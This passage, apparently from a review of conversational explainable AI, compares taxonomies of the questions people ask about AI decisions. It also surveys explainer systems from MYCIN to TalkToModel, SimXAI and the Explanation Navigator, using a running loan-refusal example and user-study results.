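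The table compares the three lists. The percentages are each category's share of the robot collection. Where a type is only part of a category, the table names the category.

| Question | Lim and Dey | Liao and colleagues | Wachowiak and colleagues | In all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it do that? | why | why | why (9.8%) | yes |
| Why didn't it do something else? | why not | why not | part of why | yes |
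| What if things were different? | what if | what if | part of potential issues (6.1%) | yes |
| How does it work? | how | how | how it decided (5.4%), technical details (2.7%) | yes |
| How sure or how good is it? | certainty | performance | assessment of its own work (10.7%) | roughly |
| What is this based on? | input | training data | how it knew (6.4%) | roughly |
| What can it do or produce? | output | output | abilities (12.6%) | roughly |
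| Who can control or change it? | control | added after the interviews | part of technical details | roughly |
| What else, or what exactly, did it do? | what else | – | details of the task (21.4%) | no |
| What would give a different result? | – | how to be that | – | no |
| What could change without affecting the result? | – | how to still be this | – | no |
| What does that term mean? What happened to other people? | – | added after the interviews | – | no |
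| What is the state of the house? How long did it take? What comes next? | – | – | surroundings (8.1%), time (6.5%), future actions (4.3%) | no |
| What does it think or feel? | – | – | mental state (6.2%) | no |

"Roughly" covers some real differences. Lim and Dey's certainty concerns one result, for example, while performance usually means accuracy over many.

The four types that clearly appear in all three lists account for at most 24 per cent of the robot questions, counting every question in the relevant categories. Including the looser matches raises this to about 54 per cent. Most of the rest are requests for plain facts, such as which ingredients went into the salad. People asked these questions most, though an explanation system might treat them as too simple to need a technique.

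The table also shows how much a list depends on where it came from. Only the IBM list, which covers systems that score and classify, includes a request for the smallest change that would alter the outcome. The participants in the robot study had not been refused anything. A lender that used the robotics list could tell Nadia how long its decision took, but not what would have to change for her to get a different one.

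Ratings of importance varied less than the frequencies did. People gave the highest ratings to questions about potential issues, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, with an average of 4.01 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and scenarios. Why-questions came second to last at 3.58, and questions about the robot's mental state came last at 3.53.

The designers at IBM ranked these two types in nearly the opposite order. Part of the reason may be that people needed the answers for different purposes. One designer explained that supply chain managers need to know why a delivery will be late, because they can't do anything about the weather but can fix a smaller problem with a phone call. A person watching a video of a robot putting eggs in a fridge has no decision to make, and might reasonably care more about whether the robot will drop them. The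 studies also measured different things, since the designers ranked whole categories on behalf of their users, while people in the robot study rated the particular questions they had just written.

### How much a fixed list catches

The IBM categories covered 73 per cent of the questions that designers reported, or 84 per cent excluding the 22 that had little to do with understanding AI. These figures overstate the coverage of the original question bank, because a question counted if it fell under a broad heading, even if the original list didn't include it. For instance, a question about the size of the training sample counted under training data. The loop for questioning planners could handle 90 per cent of the questions people wrote, but nearly all of those were why-questions, and it would have handled questions about the state of the kitchen badly.

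For household robots, the four most common of the 12 question categories cover just over half of the questions. A designer would need to include eight categories to cover 80 per cent of the questions, and 10 to cover more than 90 per cent. Dropping the rare categories is also risky, because questions about potential issues, which people rated most important, are only the ninth most common.

When a user asks a question that the list doesn't cover, the system may answer a similar question instead. Suppose Nadia asks why the bank refused her when it approved her brother, and the system handles only plain why-questions. It will probably name her debts. Those did lower her score, but her brother shares them, so they don't explain why the bank approved him and not her.

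A system built on a language model may also make something up. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a robot can't truthfully describe what it did unless it kept the relevant records and the model can read them. One person wanted to know whether the robot had checked the smoke alarm before it started cooking. If the robot never recorded such checks, a yes or no would be a guess. Better language skills can't replace missing records, so adding a question type often means collecting more data in advance.

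Refusing to answer is safer, but people may infer an answer from a refusal too. The listener in the playlist study who got no answer about lyrics assumed the answer was no. A system should therefore make clear whether the answer is no or it doesn't know.

### Imagined questions and real ones

None of the three lists came from recording what people asked a working system. Lim and Dey used scenarios, the designers at IBM relied on memory, and the people in the robot study watched robots they would never encounter. Wachowiak and colleagues expect owners to ask different questions after living with a robot for a while, perhaps fewer about its abilities and more about departures from its usual behaviour.

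In their data, people's questions depended on what they had been told. After reading a robot's report, 36 per cent of people's questions were about details of the task, compared with 16 per cent after watching a video. A typical report said only that the robot had cleaned the dishes or the windows, while a video showed how. The tasks also differed, and some reports described failures, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But it suggests that a short first explanation prompts questions about the facts it leaves out, and that a designer can't settle the list of question types before deciding what the first explanation will contain.

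The questions also varied with experience. Among people who knew little about robots, 23 per cent of questions were about details of the task and 10 per cent about the surroundings, compared with 16 and 3 per cent among the 24 people with more experience. The experienced group asked more about potential issues and how the robot made decisions. A list drawn up by robotics researchers would probably have a similar balance of questions.

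Collecting questions from real conversations avoids some of these problems. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a chatbot to discuss a model that predicts whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. They gathered more than 1,000 dialogues, in which people could respond to an answer with another question, and analysed what people most often wanted to know. But nobody's loan or safety depended on the model, and people who are merely curious may ask different questions from people who have just been refused a loan.

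*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the IBM question bank on people as they used an AI system. Several needs missing from the bank came up repeatedly. Some questions may occur to people only once they have an answer in front of them, which would explain the gaps. After their interviews, Liao and colleagues had to add questions such as why the system used a particular feature and what a term meant, and both make most sense as replies to an explanation. Nobody in the robot study received an answer, so its collection contains only opening questions. That is a serious omission for a design that begins with a short explanation and relies on people to ask for more.

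People using a real system may also ask much less than these collections suggest, which would limit the benefit of being able to answer 70 types of question. The researchers in the robot study required people to ask questions and got about 19 from each. But in a pilot of its planning tool, *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) found that people without expertise often struggled to come up with questions, asked only a narrow range of them and used the explanations less than intended.

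### Putting the questions on a menu

One remedy is to show people a menu of questions they can ask. The menu can also correct a false impression left by a short answer. If the bank gives only Nadia's debts as a reason but lists "What else counted against me?" underneath, she can see that there may have been other reasons.

But a menu of 70 questions would give users too much to read, which the short answer was meant to avoid. Even the IBM researchers combined their nine categories into six cards to save time in interviews. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* describes a program that suggests a few questions relevant to the user's current step and still lets people type their own. However, the program has to guess what the user will want to know, and follow-up questions were supposed to make that guess unnecessary. People may also take the suggested questions to be the only ones worth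 asking.

In *Tell me more*, Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024) tried a short menu of questions on a case much like Nadia's. In their study, 54 people played loan applicants and talked to a chatbot about the decision on their application. The chatbot offered six questions that served three broad purposes, such as understanding the decision or finding out what to change. For 25 people, it answered each question and stopped. The other 29 could follow up on an answer to get a written description of the chart or table they had just seen.

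Everyone asked about at least two of the three purposes. In written comments, one person called the suggested questions "a nice touch", and others liked being able to choose among several. But both groups had the menu, so the experiment can't show whether people would have asked less without it. Unlike Nadia, they were also paid to explore the chatbot.

The researchers report that people who could follow up were more satisfied and described a better understanding in their comments. Two features of the study weaken this result. The researchers compared the number of people in each group who gave each rating, but the follow-up group had four more people, so it would have produced more favourable ratings by size alone. Also, only people who could follow up could get a description in ordinary words. Several people who couldn't follow up complained that the charts were too technical, and one asked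 for more information about why the application had failed. They might have been just as satisfied if the chatbot's first answer had been in plain language.

Ten of the 29 people with follow-ups never asked about the third purpose, compared with two of the 25 without them. Wijekoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the follow-ups had already given people what they needed. The chatbot's log can't show whether they stopped for that reason or because they had grown tired of the study, which took the follow-up group about 18 minutes on average and the others less than 13.

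## Asking a model about its predictions: from MYCIN to SimXAI

A menu offers only the questions its designer thought of. A conversational explainer that takes questions in the user's own words has to work out what each one means, get the answer from the model and keep track of what it has already said. Attempts to build one go back to the 1970s, when MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections, gave users the commands WHY and HOW.

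MYCIN reasoned with if-then rules and asked the doctor for any facts it lacked. If the doctor replied to a question with WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule that needed the fact. HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. If Nadia's bank used such a program and it asked how long she had held her job, WHY might display a rule that subtracts 10 points for less than a year. These answers took little extra programming, because MYCIN had to keep track of its goals and rules anyway. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, its developers Scott, Clancey and colleagues also gave a practical motive, arguing that experts and non-experts would accept advice more readily from a program that could explain its actions.

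*Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) reviewed the faults of these early explanations. Their layout matched that of the program's rules, and users often found it hard to follow. They included internal arithmetic, repeated any step the program had taken twice, and gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview. They also handled "why not?" questions badly. A record of the rules a program used leaves out the ones that failed, and even a full record would contain countless reasons why something didn't happen, nearly all irrelevant.

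By the late 1980s, researchers were building programs that planned an explanation in parts and could repair it. Alison Cawsey studied how instructors explain electronic circuits and turned their habits into rules for a program, which describes a component, explains its behaviour and then summarises. It can describe the component through its parts or by analogy with a component the listener already knows. The program in *Generating Interactive Explanations* (Cawsey, 1991) lets users interrupt, deals with the interruption and then resumes the explanation.

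To repair an explanation, a program has to know what the explanation was meant to do. Moore and Paris argued in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* that a program must therefore be able to reason about its own earlier statements. If it stores the plan behind each statement, it can find the part the user is asking about, see how it first explained that part, and try another way.

Gilbert saw that repair makes it safer to say little. He describes a strategy of "maximum presumption", in which speakers assume that the listener already knows everything necessary and rely on the listener to ask if not. Speakers then don't have to question the listener first or work out what the listener believes. Like a short first explanation, the strategy works only if listeners notice what they are missing.

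### Turning a question into a command

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced TalkToModel in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. The system answers typed questions about models that sort cases into categories, such as patients with and without diabetes. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language. TalkToModel then runs the command on the model being explained and puts the result into a ready-made sentence.

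In one example, a user asks what a model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The command selects those patients, gets the predictions, raises each BMI and gets the predictions again. According to the reply, the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent. Later, the user asks which two features matter more than BMI "for these people". One operation in the programming language retrieves the group the user last selected in the conversation, so the answer still concerns the over-30s. The two features are glucose and the pedigree function, a measure that reflects family history.

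The user doesn't have to choose among feature importance methods, which often disagree. TalkToModel runs several and keeps the one whose top features affect the prediction most. It measures the effect of a set of features as:

F = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f(x) is the model's output for the person, m marks the features to disturb, and εₙ is the nth of N small random changes. The symbol ⊙ applies each change to the marked features only. TalkToModel calculates F for a method's top feature, then its top two, and so on, and adds up the results.

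Suppose one method ranks Nadia's debts first and her late payment second, while another ranks her new job first and her debts second. In this made-up example, disturbing her debts moves her score by 6 points on average, and disturbing her debts and late payment together moves it by 7, so the first method gets 6 + 7 = 13. Disturbing her job moves her score by 1 point on average, and disturbing her job and debts together moves it by 6, so the second method gets 1 + 6 = 7. TalkToModel would use the first method because its total is higher. A bank could use the same test to decide which reason to put in a short answer.

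Because the language model only translates, it can't invent a result. TalkToModel also blocks any translation that isn't a valid command, but a valid command may still be the wrong one. On reworded test questions, the best version produced exactly the right command for 64 per cent of questions about credit, 66 per cent about criminal reoffending and 77 per cent about diabetes. When a question needed a combination of operations that was missing from the training examples, the figures fell to between 24 and 51 per cent. The programming language can express 30 of the 31 questions that Slack and colleagues took from the IBM question bank, but TalkToModel wouldn't necessarily understand someone who asked them.

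In the original user study, 45 health workers and 13 people trained in machine learning answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. They used TalkToModel for five questions and a dashboard with charts and controls for the other five.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions they could answer | 75% | 86% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66% | 92% |
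| Machine learning group: questions they could answer | 74% | 94% |
| Machine learning group: correct, of those answered | 63% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

This was strong evidence in 2022 that typing a question could be quicker and more reliable than searching through charts. Much of the advantage came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. These two questions caused nearly half of the mistakes on the dashboard. Dashboard users had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the features to answer them, so a better dashboard might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also supplied the questions, so participants never had to realise that there was something to ask.

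### One language model and eleven functions

Nguyen and colleagues developed SimXAI, which replaces TalkToModel's translator and ready-made sentences with a single language model that can call 11 functions. One function returns a prediction, and the others answer types of question such as why, why not, what if and how accurate the predictions are. Each function has a short description of what it does and what information it needs. SimXAI is easier to adapt because a bank would only have to connect the functions to its own model, whereas TalkToModel needs tens of thousands of generated training examples for each new dataset.

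Suppose a loan officer has been asking SimXAI why the bank refused Nadia, and then types "and if she earned more?" The table shows how SimXAI's algorithm processes the question. The income and the new score are invented.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to call a function | Yes, because only the bank's model can produce the new result |
| Choose the function | The what-if function, which runs the model on a changed application |
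| Fill in what the function needs | It needs a complete application, including the new income |
| Search the dialogue for anything missing | "She" is Nadia, so her other details stay the same, but nobody has mentioned an amount |
| Ask the user for the rest | SimXAI asks how much more, and the officer types "$500 a month" |
| Run the function | The bank's model returns 590 points |
| Write the answer | Nadia would still be 10 points short of a loan |

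If the officer then types "and $1,000?", the dialogue supplies both the person and the fact that the amount is income. TalkToModel can misinterpret this kind of follow-up. In one conversation, a user asked what it would predict if a patient's glucose was 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50, set the patient's BMI to 105 and changed its prediction to diabetes. In the same conversation, SimXAI set the glucose to 105, and the prediction didn't change.

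The language model makes every decision in the table except the prediction, so it can go wrong in new ways. It might assume an amount when it should ask for one. It might also choose no function at the first step and answer from general knowledge. That is fine if the officer asks what a credit history is, but if the question is why the bank refused Nadia, a general answer about why banks refuse people could sound convincing and be wrong about this bank's model.

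Nguyen and colleagues tested how often the language model chose the right function. It was right for 86 per cent of 462 single questions and 88 per cent of 26 questions in short conversations. In two sets of longer conversations, it was right for 92.5 per cent of 40 questions and 96 per cent of 31. They suggest that the earlier conversation helps the model work out what users want. But the longer conversations contained so few questions that one or two mistakes change the percentage noticeably. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote those conversations, in some cases after reading the descriptions of the 11 functions. Real users may ask questions that fit the functions less neatly.

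These scores measure only whether the right function was chosen. TalkToModel's mistake about glucose would have counted as correct, because it ran the right kind of operation on the wrong feature. In a separate check of questions that depended on earlier turns, SimXAI used the conversation sensibly for 91 per cent of the questions in one set and 95 per cent in the other.

SimXAI also has to report the result accurately. Its answers were faithful to what the function had returned in 94 per cent of cases in one test and 92 per cent in another. Its conversation is more natural than TalkToModel's, but roughly one answer in 14 contains an unsupported or distorted statement, an error that TalkToModel's ready-made sentences largely prevent. The tests didn't check whether the function's output was true of the model. If a feature importance method wrongly attributed the prediction to Nadia's job,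 SimXAI could repeat the mistake and its answer would still count as accurate.

Thirty people without special training then used both systems to answer multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model. The two systems used the same underlying explanations and differed only in the part that handles the conversation.

| | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of the questions people answered | 59% | 92% |
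| Turns in the conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| "Appropriate amount of information", out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| "Only gave needed information", out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| People who preferred it | 5 | 24 |

The two ratings of information correspond roughly to the two halves of Grice's maxim, and SimXAI did better on both. A system that misunderstands a question gives people information they don't need and leaves out what they do need, so misunderstanding alone could explain both low scores.

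People said they couldn't answer 24 questions with each system, but they gave 100 wrong answers with TalkToModel and only 19 with SimXAI. When TalkToModel misinterpreted a question, people evidently often accepted its reply. Misunderstanding a follow-up question can therefore be worse than refusing to answer it, because the user leaves with a definite answer to a different question.

TalkToModel's 59 per cent is far below the 92 per cent that health workers achieved with it in 2022, although both studies used the diabetes data and both figures exclude questions that people said they couldn't answer. The participants and questions were different. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included some questions that took several turns to answer, which TalkToModel handles worst. SimXAI's lead would probably be smaller if people asked mostly self-contained questions.

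### Chat against a dashboard

Both user studies measured whether people could look something up while using the system. A loan officer also has to decide when to trust the model, and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps with that. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Each of 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's advice, which was right for seven of the ten.

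One group got the advice without explanations. A second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. A third got the same five by clicking on questions in a chat. A fourth used a version of this chat that also referred to the features participants had relied on in their first decision. The fifth typed questions to a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat with buttons | Chat with reminders | Chat with GPT-4 |
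|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The differences in correct decisions were small enough to be due to chance, and every group did worse than the AI system would have done alone. Explanations of any kind made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed. People who chatted with GPT-4 did this most often, and significantly more often than those with the dashboard. They also spent nearly twice as long on the task.

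The two button-based chats and the dashboard did not differ significantly in how well people said they understood the system, or in how much they trusted it. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard.

The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower than the other three explanation groups on the study's one objective measure of understanding. But this measure is flawed because it compares the three features that people said had influenced their own decision with the features that mattered most to the AI. Someone who understood that the AI relied on credit history, but gave more weight to income in their own decision, would get a low score. The stronger evidence against the GPT-4 chat is how often people abandoned correct answers.

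He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have received an explanation think they understand more than they do. A language model's fluent sentences might strengthen the illusion. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the pattern in the table. SimXAI may carry the same risk, since it also puts explanations into fluent language. Its user study had no task in which people could over-rely on the model.

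### Chat against a page of questions and answers

People using a dashboard have to find and interpret charts, so a chat can beat it just by putting the results into words. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) gives chat a harder test. In the experiment, 42 people predicted how many bicycles a hire service would rent out in a given hour. All of them could see a model's prediction and a graph of how each feature, such as temperature or time of day, raised or lowered it. Some could also ask an assistant built on a language model questions, while the others had a fixed page of questions and answers about how to read the graphs.

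The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Participants first practised on 16 cases and saw the true number of rentals after each one. Then, without the help, they made predictions for new cases and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| | Chat | Fixed page | For comparison |
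|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model alone) |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between chat and page was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but 42 people are too few to tell. The results are compatible with chat raising scores on how the model worked by about 15 percentage points, or lowering them by about 9. The study also had no group without help, so participants may have beaten the model because of the graphs, the practice or their own knowledge of when people cycle.

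The fixed page had a great advantage because the researchers wrote it around common questions from a trial run and the topics they had designed the assistant to cover. When designers can find out in advance what people will ask, a page may work about as well as a chat, without the risk of made-up answers. A chat should be more useful when the question depends on the case, as with "and if she earned more?", because no page can list the result for every person and income.

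The timing of the test may also matter. TalkToModel and SimXAI did well when people could consult them while answering, whereas Kruschel's participants had to rely on memory. So far, the evidence supports conversation as a quick way to get a particular fact about a model, but the evidence that it improves people's mental models is much weaker.

People in both of Kruschel's groups made only modest use of the help, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment and could earn a bonus of up to £8 for accurate predictions. The researchers suggest that people may have found the task too easy to need to ask questions, or may have already learned enough from the graphs.

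### How often people ask

In other experiments, people have asked many questions. In *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024) built a program that classified a beer, a basketball player or a thyroid patient and then answered users' questions. At first it gave only the classification, such as that the beer was a Blanche. If the user asked why, it gave the beer's pale colour and low bitterness and strength as reasons. The user could then ask what a term meant, what range of values counted as low, or why the beer wasn't a different style.

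Users asked for an explanation in 57 of 60 conversations and made 331 requests in all, or nearly six per conversation. Only one person accepted the program's claim right after the first explanation. Most of those who accepted it did so after a counterfactual, such as that the beer would be a Porter if its colour were brown.

Stepin and colleagues apply Grice's maxim to counterfactuals. Some systems list several at once, which may break the rule against saying too much, because one or two might be enough. Their program gave one at a time and waited for the user's response. Users asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 counterfactuals, and most then stopped after the second. These results suggest that showing one at a time spared people a list they often didn't want, but that the program's first choice was often not enough. Nadia might also ask for an alternative if the bank told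 her to pay off $4,000 and she didn't have the money.

But the setting encouraged questions. The researchers told participants to keep interacting until they could make an informed decision, and the participants knew nothing about the data beforehand. The program's opening claim also gave no reason. A person who has heard no explanation knows that one is missing, whereas Nadia already has one reason, her debts.

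In the SimXAI study, by contrast, people took about ten turns to answer nine set questions, so they probably asked few questions of their own. He and colleagues didn't let participants in the chat groups move on until they had viewed at least two kinds of explanation, so we can't tell from their study how many would have chosen to view any.

When Gilbert compared earlier studies in 1989, he found that explanations were common throughout conversations between people but rare when people used computers. They were rare even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer, so poor answers can't be the only reason. He suggested that people didn't expect computers to explain themselves well, and that talking to one felt strange. Both reasons have probably weakened now that chatbots are familiar, but the bicycle experiment suggests that people can still leave a capable assistant largely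 unused.

Gilbert's account of what prompts a question may explain more of the variation. People usually want an explanation when something surprises them. They first try to explain it to themselves, and ask only if they fail or seriously doubt their own answer. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, similarly list agreement with the system, along with expertise and the types of explanation available, as something that might affect whether people seek explanations. On this view, a loan officer who expected the bank to accept Nadia will ask why it refused her, but one who expected a refusal probably won't, even if the model refused her for a bad reason.

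A first explanation can also remove the surprise that would have led to a question. Hearing about her debts may do this for Nadia. Chat can correct a misreading only if something in the conversation reveals it.

The alternative is to give some explanations automatically. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed research on both kinds of explanation in earlier advisory systems and observed that there was still little understanding of how people benefit from using them. Automatic explanations reach people who wouldn't have asked, but also people who don't need them. Gilbert thought that a system could in principle work out whether a user could explain a result unaided, and offer an explanation only if not. But he doubted that systems could learn enough about their users to do this well, because a typical exchange with a computer reveals so little about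 the user.

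## When people do not know what was left out: the Explanation Navigator

A system that waits for questions can't help someone who has misread its first explanation and sees nothing to ask about. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studies how such misreadings arise and presents a chatbot built to correct them.

They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each person looked at the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had scored his application using six factors, such as his number of past loans and the share of payments he made on time. He got 31 out of 100 and needed 50.

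### Three explanations and four questions

The participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: first a feature importance chart, then a counterfactual, and then a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve plots the scores the model gives a single applicant as a program changes one factor step by step and keeps the others fixed. Nadia's curve for debt would pass through 570 at her current debt and 600 at $4,000 less.

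An ICE curve shows how a score would change, but not what made it low. Suppose each extra $1,000 in savings would add 20 points to Nadia's score, making her savings curve steep. If she has the same savings as the average applicant, her savings still explain none of the 60 points between her score and the average of 630.

For each explanation, participants answered four questions using only what was in front of them. No explanation contained enough information to answer all four. For each question that couldn't be answered from an explanation, the table shows how many people out of nine worked out an answer from it anyway.

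| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three factors affected the score most? | can answer | 7 | 9 |
| Did this factor raise or lower the score? | can answer | 4 | 6 |
| If this factor increased, would the score go up or down? | 4 | 1 | can answer |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | can answer | can answer |

Three factors had lowered Alex's score, and one participant said that "their values were low and we need to increase them". By that reasoning, Nadia should borrow more, because her debts lowered her score. She would know from common sense not to do that, but common sense helps less with a factor such as the number of past loans.

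Seven of the nine people took the factors in the counterfactual to be the most important ones. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would reach the target, so it can omit the factor that hurt the result most. All nine judged importance from the slope or shape of the ICE curves. One said that the payment rate "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". All nine also expected Alex's curves to apply to other applicants.

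The researchers may even have been too generous in what they counted as a supported use. They included adding up the effects of changing several factors, with each effect read from its own curve. But each curve holds the other factors fixed, and in a neural network the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the sum can be wrong.

The interviews probably made people look more careless than they are, because handing someone a chart and asking which three factors mattered most implies that the chart contains the answer. The researchers' later study reduced this pressure by adding a "cannot tell" option.

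### Why more explanations didn't help

Next, the participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained everything they needed to answer the four questions. Many still relied on one favourite. One person had inferred the most important factors from the ICE curves, found that the feature importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another dismissed the chart, saying "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for", and went on using the curves for everything.

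Participants then questioned a chatbot that worked like earlier conversational explainers. They found the right information more easily, but often kept their misreading. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that a factor was important because it appeared in the counterfactual. The chatbot had answered the question without saying why the first explanation couldn't answer it.

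Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term adapted from software engineering. An explanation hides most of the details of how a program produced it, and it leaks when a reader needs those details to judge what follows from it. An ICE curve works well for showing a reader what paying on time would do, but it leaks if the reader wants to know which factor mattered most.

All nine people had committed to answers before they saw the dashboard or the chatbot. The interviews are evidence that extra information often fails to correct a misreading, but people who saw several explanations from the start might not have made the same mistake.

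### Assuming that the information is enough

The mistake about counterfactuals resembles an implicature, a conclusion drawn from what a speaker chose to mention. If a cooperative person names two factors, the listener can reasonably assume those two mattered most. But here a program picked the factors because they made the smallest change, and the listener had no way of knowing that. The advice to raise every factor with a negative contribution is harder to trace to anything implied; people supplied their own theory of how the chart worked. In both cases, they assumed the explanation was enough to answer the question.

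People make the same assumption outside AI. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a hypothetical scenario, but some received only about half the information that others had. They argue that people rarely consider what they might be missing, and so assume they have enough information. This study is closer to Nadia's position than the interviews are, because the bank's short answer leaves out three of her four reasons, whereas Alex's feature importance chart was meant to cover what had affected his score.

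People may be especially likely to read too much into an explanation that is easy to follow. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk. Participants marked statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They understood what a feature importance chart showed (68 per cent correct) better than what a counterfactual showed (53 per cent), but they were better at recognising what the counterfactual left out. People who drew unsupported conclusions from the feature importance chart were also more confident than those who saw that the conclusions didn't follow.

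Harder explanations didn't always make people better at noticing what was left out, however. When the explanation was the model itself, people got only 50 per cent right on what it showed, yet they weren't significantly better at spotting its gaps than with the two easier explanations. Even for counterfactuals, only 39 per cent correctly chose "cannot infer", while random guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent.

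### Feeling that you understand

In 2002, psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named a related problem the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how things such as bicycles and crossbows work, then rate their understanding lower after trying to explain them. In their loan study, He and colleagues suspected this illusion but didn't test for it.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) had participants explore a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded to show how far it raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

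| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people got fewer than three of the eight questions right; guessing would have given about 1.9. So they had learned something, but less than they thought. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 without explanations, so the explanations weren't the main source of the overconfidence. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

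The two groups discovered their ignorance at different points. People with a moderator lowered their ratings after writing an explanation, which took them about 11 minutes. Those working alone spent under seven minutes, and their ratings hardly changed until they saw their mistakes. A bank could try something similar by asking Nadia what she plans to change before she reapplies. If she took the exercise seriously, her answer might reveal a misreading that she would never have thought to ask about.

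In experiments on diagnosing illness, *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* found that even a brief piece of relevant knowledge could make people substantially overconfident, and that this confidence affected how willing they were to seek more information. A short first explanation could have the same effect and so discourage the questions that are supposed to complete it.

A general warning may not be enough to prompt questions. Kruschel and colleagues told participants, before they began predicting bicycle rentals, that the model was imperfect and that the hire service had had trouble with inaccurate predictions. The participants still made only modest use of the help available. They knew that the model made errors, but they couldn't tell from this what they themselves had misunderstood.

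### Pairing explanations in advance

A designer could instead anticipate the misreading and give a second explanation with the first. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, suggest choosing pairs in which each explanation addresses what people tend to infer wrongly from the other.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A feature importance chart shows that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient may conclude that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think those two factors matter most, but the chart shows that cholesterol contributed more.

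The proposal has four criteria. The second explanation should add something new, differ in how broad or detailed it is, avoid repetition, and share enough with the first for people to connect them. It measures the information that explanation Y adds to explanation X as:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount X and Y share. If a counterfactual contained ten units of information and shared three with the chart, it would add seven. The highest gain comes from a pair with no overlap, but such a pair would fail the fourth criterion, so the formula isn't enough on its own to choose a pair. The proposal suggests measuring information by length or the number of new concepts, but doesn't calculate the gain for any real pair or test any pair on users.

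The later interviews show a weakness in this idea. The dashboard included the same pair as the heart attack example, feature importance and a counterfactual, yet people used one explanation to confirm their misreading of another. Showing a pair at the start might still prevent misreadings, though it can't correct them once people have made them.

### What the Navigator adds

Research on teaching may explain why the dashboard and the ordinary chatbot failed. Students often keep a misconception after reading the correct explanation. They are more likely to give it up if the text names the misconception, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative.

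The Explanation Navigator applies this to a conversation about a chart. Suppose Nadia has a feature importance chart showing that her new job lowered her score by 10 points, and she asks, "Would I get the loan if I stayed in this job for another year?" The Navigator first identifies this as a question about the effect of a change, then checks whether the chart can answer it. An ordinary conversational explainer would skip this check and use a method that answers her question.

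The Navigator tells her that the chart can't show the effect of a change because it compares her current details with those of an average applicant. Finally, it shows her an ICE curve for time in the job and explains why she should look there. In this invented case, the curve levels off at 580 points, so waiting wouldn't be enough. The original chart stays on the screen so that she can compare the two. If she had asked which factor lowered her score most, the Navigator would have answered from the chart without mentioning its limits.

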